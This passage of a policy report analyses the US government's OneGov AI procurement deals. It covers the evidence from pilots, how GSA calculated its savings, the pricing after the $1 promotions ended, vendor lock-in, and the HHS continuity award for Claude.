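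The more specific pilot results come from state governments. The Pennsylvania pilot that OpenAI cited in 2025 and the Utah pilot that Anthropic cited in October 2026 give reasons to try ChatGPT and Claude Code, but they are not results of OneGov. In the four-week Utah pilot, 34 developers at 10 state agencies used Claude Code. By the end, 71 percent of them, or about 24 people, reported having saved at least 20 hours each.

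The 20 hours saved over four weeks in Utah is about an hour per working day, while the 95 minutes a day reported in Pennsylvania would add up to nearly 32 hours over the same period. Both effects are large if accurate. But the Utah figure is based on developers' own estimates, and programming is one of the tasks at which AI is most useful. An HHS employee who summarises documents might save much less.

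No public study seems to have compared federal employees who got a OneGov tool with similar employees who did not. Relevant work by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, mostly covers the period before the deals. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that 11 agencies had increased their generative AI uses from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. That increase came before OneGov existed, so the programme should not be credited with all the growth that followed.

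A separate GAO review helps explain why evaluations are scarce. It examined 44 AI contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and found that agencies did not systematically collect lessons from them, FedScoop reported. Many projects were also too new to have results. Most federal AI uses in the 2025 inventories were still in pilots or had not started, according to FedScoop.

### The savings figures

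GSA has published much more precise figures for savings. In May 2026 it put OneGov's savings at $1.15 billion, including ordinary software as well as AI. By mid-August the total was over $1.6 billion, according to *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* (Robles, 2026). In September GSA reported $1.68 billion, of which about $1.4 billion came from AI agreements.

Dividing $1.4 billion by 3.5 million people gives $400 each, which is in the range of what the vendors charge. Claude for Government had a list price of $720 per person per year, and the $15 monthly licence fee that OpenAI later waived would come to $180 a year. GSA therefore appears to have multiplied the difference between a normal price and the promotional price by the number of people with access. It does not seem to have published the formula.

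If that is the method, the accuracy of the result depends heavily on what agencies would have bought without the discount. A department that gave a chatbot to 3 million people, 500,000 of whom used it daily, roughly as at the Defense Department, could report savings of $1.2 billion at $400 per person. The deal would actually have saved it $200 million if it would otherwise have bought licences only for the daily users, and nothing if it would have bought none.

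The $1.4 billion in reported savings depends on access, so it does not measure use. Nor does it measure benefit, because a discount on software doesn't show that anyone worked faster or better with it. A vendor could increase the reported savings by raising its list price. A calculation based on discounts also leaves out what agencies spent on security reviews, training and setting up accounts.

The normal price is also uncertain. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* warned that agencies risked overpaying on the MAS because prices there varied so much. When the same product has several prices, the saving depends on which one GSA uses for comparison.

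A GSA spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the AI use and savings were "real, measurable results", according to an article in Government Executive. GSA's inspector general planned a fiscal year 2026 audit of whether OneGov had measurable targets and "accurately calculates reported savings estimates", MeriTalk reported. The inspector general does not appear to have published it by late October 2026.

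## What happened when the promotional prices ended

In autumn 2026, agencies had to decide whether AI tools they had been getting for about a dollar were worth a higher price. FedScoop reported that ChatGPT subscriptions did not renew automatically, and Carahsoft warned buyers of Claude that "offer and access expire after September 30, 2026." An agency that did nothing would lose the tool, so a paid order is decent evidence that someone there wanted to keep it.

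Very few such orders are public. By early December, HHS seems to have been the only agency to announce a specific purchase to keep one of the three chatbots. Agencies using Gemini had not faced the decision, because Google kept extending its 47-cent price.

### The new prices

OpenAI was the first company to agree new terms. On 10 September, GSA announced that agencies would get 50 percent off ChatGPT usage for 27 months from 1 October, with no platform fee, minimum order or spending commitment. State, local and tribal governments could buy on the same terms. OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month, Will reported. Carahsoft had been telling ChatGPT customers to expect prices based on their number of users, so agencies that had budgeted on that basis had 20 days to revise their budgets.

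Some of the less publicised terms may matter as much as the discount. According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post that draws on GSA's offers page, OpenAI must give GSA data on use and savings, and the two will assess progress after a year. GSA published figures for access during the promotional year. If it releases the data from OpenAI, the public could finally see figures for use. The agreement also includes "most-favored pricing" protections, which normally require a vendor to match the best price it gives comparable customers.

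Anthropic took longer. It first extended its $1 offer by a month, to 31 October (Will's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, 2026). Four days before the extension ended, GSA announced a 40 percent discount on usage, again with no minimum purchase (FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026). The discount covers Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the interface that lets an agency's own software call the models. Anthropic had also made Claude for Government generally available on 30 September, with coding and agent features close to those of the commercial version. Agencies were therefore deciding whether to pay for a better product than the one most of them had tried.

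In September, Google extended its offer to 15 November, a Sunday. GSA's website did not list a second extension, to 28 February 2027, until the following Tuesday, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026). Google declined to comment. It may have extended the offer again to win users from rivals that now charge for use, or just to allow more time to negotiate.

USAi, GSA's testing platform, stopped being free at the start of September. Agencies now pay a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", and GSA did not respond when asked for specifics (*USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, Will, 2026). Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, argued in October that the platform was worth paying for because GSA handles "most of the boring work", including purchasing, testing and security approval that takes months (FedScoop's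 *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free*, 2026). An agency that buys ChatGPT through OneGov avoids the platform fee but has to do more of that work itself.

The table shows the prices GSA listed in late November, with Google's exact end date added.

| Tool | Promotional price | Price in late November 2026 | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off usage | December 2028 |
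| Claude | $1 | 40% off usage | January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Unchanged | 28 February 2027 |
| Grok | $0.42 per agency | Unchanged | March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | Unchanged | March 2027 |
| USAi | Free | Platform fee plus usage | Not listed |

### How the bill changes

Under the promotional price, an agency paid the same amount no matter how many people used the tool. Under consumption-based pricing, the vendor charges for each token (a short fragment of text) that the model reads or writes, minus the discount.

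Suppose 2,000 of an agency's 10,000 employees use a chatbot on each of 250 working days a year. If each sends 10 prompts a day, and each prompt and its answer total 2,000 tokens, each user goes through 5 million tokens a year. Token prices differ between models, and vendors usually charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads, so this example assumes a round $10 per million tokens before the discount.

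 The $10 is an illustration and not a price that OpenAI or Anthropic has quoted.

| Who uses the tool | Tokens per year | List price | With 50% off | With 40% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 people chatting | 10 billion | $100,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| All 10,000 chatting | 50 billion | $500,000 | $250,000 | $300,000 |
| 1,800 chatting, 200 running agents | 109 billion | $1,090,000 | $545,000 | $654,000 |

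In the last row, 200 employees have switched to agents, which read whole files and work through many steps, and each employee uses 2 million tokens a day. These employees are 2 percent of the workforce but account for 92 percent of the bill. The table applies the same token price to both discounts, but real prices differ between vendors, so the vendor with the larger discount is not necessarily cheaper.

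Paying for usage costs less than paying per user for an agency whose employees mostly chat. At the $15 monthly fee that OpenAI waived, this agency would have paid $1.8 million a year for 10,000 accounts, including the 8,000 that nobody opened. At Anthropic's July list price of $60 a month for Claude for Government, it would have paid $7.2 million.

The research firm Gartner said consumption-based pricing makes costs hard to predict because vendors are not transparent about how they calculate and bill tokens, FedScoop reported. Tracy Woo, an analyst at Forrester, another research firm, warned that "a small group of power users can drive a disproportionate share of costs". Unpredictable costs are a bigger problem for a federal agency than for most companies, because an agency cannot legally spend more than Congress has given it.

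GSA's buying guide also warns that usage costs "can grow quickly" and advises agencies to set limits and review consumption reports. Limits would make the bill predictable, but they would mostly affect the heaviest users, who may benefit most from the tool.

### The lock-in argument

In a March 2026 paper on the OneGov prices, Jessica Tillipman, an associate dean at George Washington University who specialises in procurement law, had predicted that renewal would be difficult. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote. FedScoop quoted the main steps of her argument. A $1 price makes a purchase look almost riskless, but most of the real costs come later. During the cheap year, employees get used to a tool and offices organise their work around it. The vendor knows that by the time the price rises, switching means undoing all of that and paying for a replacement.

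The lock-in Tillipman described is mostly behavioural. An agency may be technically able to switch chatbots, but people tend to keep the one they have because switching is a nuisance. As a personal example, Tillipman told a webinar in August that having to destroy a Claude account full of projects would bring on tears. The Federal Acquisition Regulation already warns about vendors that price below cost to win a contract and hope to recover the money on later ones. Tillipman advised agencies to secure the later terms during the promotion, while they could still walk away.

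Mike Horton, formerly the Transportation Department's acting chief AI officer, said in FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*, "They're trying to lock me into their product." He predicted that the price could go from $1 a year to "a million dollars a minute".

GSA says the cheap year was a trial. Lawrence Hale, a senior GSA technology buyer, said the offers were deliberately time-limited to lower the barrier to entry. Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try the technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". She also argued that the government loses bargaining power when agencies buy separately, which implies that GSA could regain some of it by negotiating for all of them.

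GSA denies on its offers page that OneGov creates lock-in, saying agencies can still choose their products and must follow the usual competition rules. This does not address Tillipman's objection, which is about habits. An agency can be allowed to switch products but not want the trouble of doing so.

Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, had a better reply to the complaint about hidden costs. She said the discount did not create those costs, because an agency that paid full price for a licence would still have to pay for integration and maintenance. She added that a deal is only good if the buyer gets something it needs for less than it was willing to pay.

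In December 2025 Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop that the renewal price would not be $1, and that vendors would base it on measured use and explain what the service cost them to run. He was right that the price would not be $1. But the public terms don't include the vendors' costs, and give only a percentage off a list price that the vendor sets.

The discounts count against the strong form of Tillipman's prediction. If agencies had lost all their leverage, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had little reason to give them 40 or 50 percent off for more than two years without asking for a commitment. Competition probably explains much of the discounting, since an agency unhappy with either price could still get Gemini for 47 cents.

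The timing of the new terms supports Tillipman's argument. Agencies learned OpenAI's terms 20 days before the old price ended and Anthropic's four days before. Google's second extension appeared two days after the first had lapsed. Agencies had spent a year adopting these tools without knowing what they would cost afterwards, which Tillipman had urged them to avoid.

### The HHS award

HHS provides the most direct test of the lock-in argument. On 19 October, 12 days before the $1 offer was due to end, it gave notice that it intended to award Anthropic a contract without competition, known as a sole-source award. Alder reported that HHS called it a "limited continuity of services award", to keep Claude running while the department prepared a competition. Alder's report did not give the award's value or length, and it was unclear which of the department's Claude agreements the award would continue.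 HHS and Anthropic did not answer FedScoop's questions.

HHS justified the award by arguing that only Claude could meet its needs, because "the requirement is continuity of the existing Claude deployment". This is close to circular, since a requirement to keep Claude excludes every other product. Ordinary business chatbots also offer most of the functions HHS listed, such as drafting and summarisation.

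HHS had also taken the opposite position in March, telling employees to move their work to "one of the department's other approved enterprise AI solutions", according to an email quoted in Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool*. If other tools could replace Claude after a weekend's notice in March, it is hard to see why they couldn't after months of notice in October.

Tillipman told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. If switching was too painful or expensive, Tillipman said, HHS had negotiated poorly despite all the warnings. Tillipman added that wanting to avoid the trouble of switching was "not a normal justification" for skipping competition.

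There is a reasonable case for a short bridge contract. HHS employees had already lost Claude for five weeks in the spring, and a second interruption would have been disruptive even if other chatbots could do the work. HHS also says it will eventually buy through a competitive blanket purchase agreement, under which several vendors qualify and the department orders from them as needed. In October it was unclear whether that competition had started. But HHS could probably have started it earlier, since the end of the promotion was no surprise and the department had been consulting vendors about a larger purchase since June.

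HHS may have paid to keep Claude because it was locked in or because it liked the product, and the award alone doesn't show which. Employees also had ChatGPT and Gemini, so their continued demand for Claude may reflect a preference for it. Comparing the tools on the same work would help distinguish the two explanations, and the parallel pilots HHS planned over the summer could provide that comparison.

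### Who else has paid

The largest known paid contract linked to OneGov is for office software. FedScoop reported in early 2026 that the Transportation Department had chosen Google Workspace under a five-year, $89 million contract, which Google and Carahsoft executives said was made possible by the OneGov savings. That is roughly $350 per year for each of the about 50,000 employees to be moved. The contract shows that a department will pay substantial sums after a OneGov discount, but it provides little evidence of demand for chatbots because Workspace is mainly email, documents and storage.

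Birgit Smeltzer said in August that some agencies had negotiated their own contracts outside GSA, which suggests that there are other paying customers, but did not name them. OPM planned to expand its use of AI after the OpenAI agreement. HHS, the first agency to take the $1 ChatGPT offer, does not seem to have said whether it now pays for ChatGPT too.

No agency appears to have announced that it let ChatGPT or Claude lapse. This is only weak evidence of renewal, because an agency that closed a few hundred unused accounts would have no reason to publicise it. Because the new terms have no minimum purchase, an agency can also sign up and spend almost nothing, so even a count of renewals would not show how much employees valued the tools.

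Anthropic estimates that its new discounts will save the government $1 billion. If that is 40 percent of the list price, government spending on Claude would total $1.5 billion by January 2029, or about $55 million a month, for usage worth $2.5 billion at list price.
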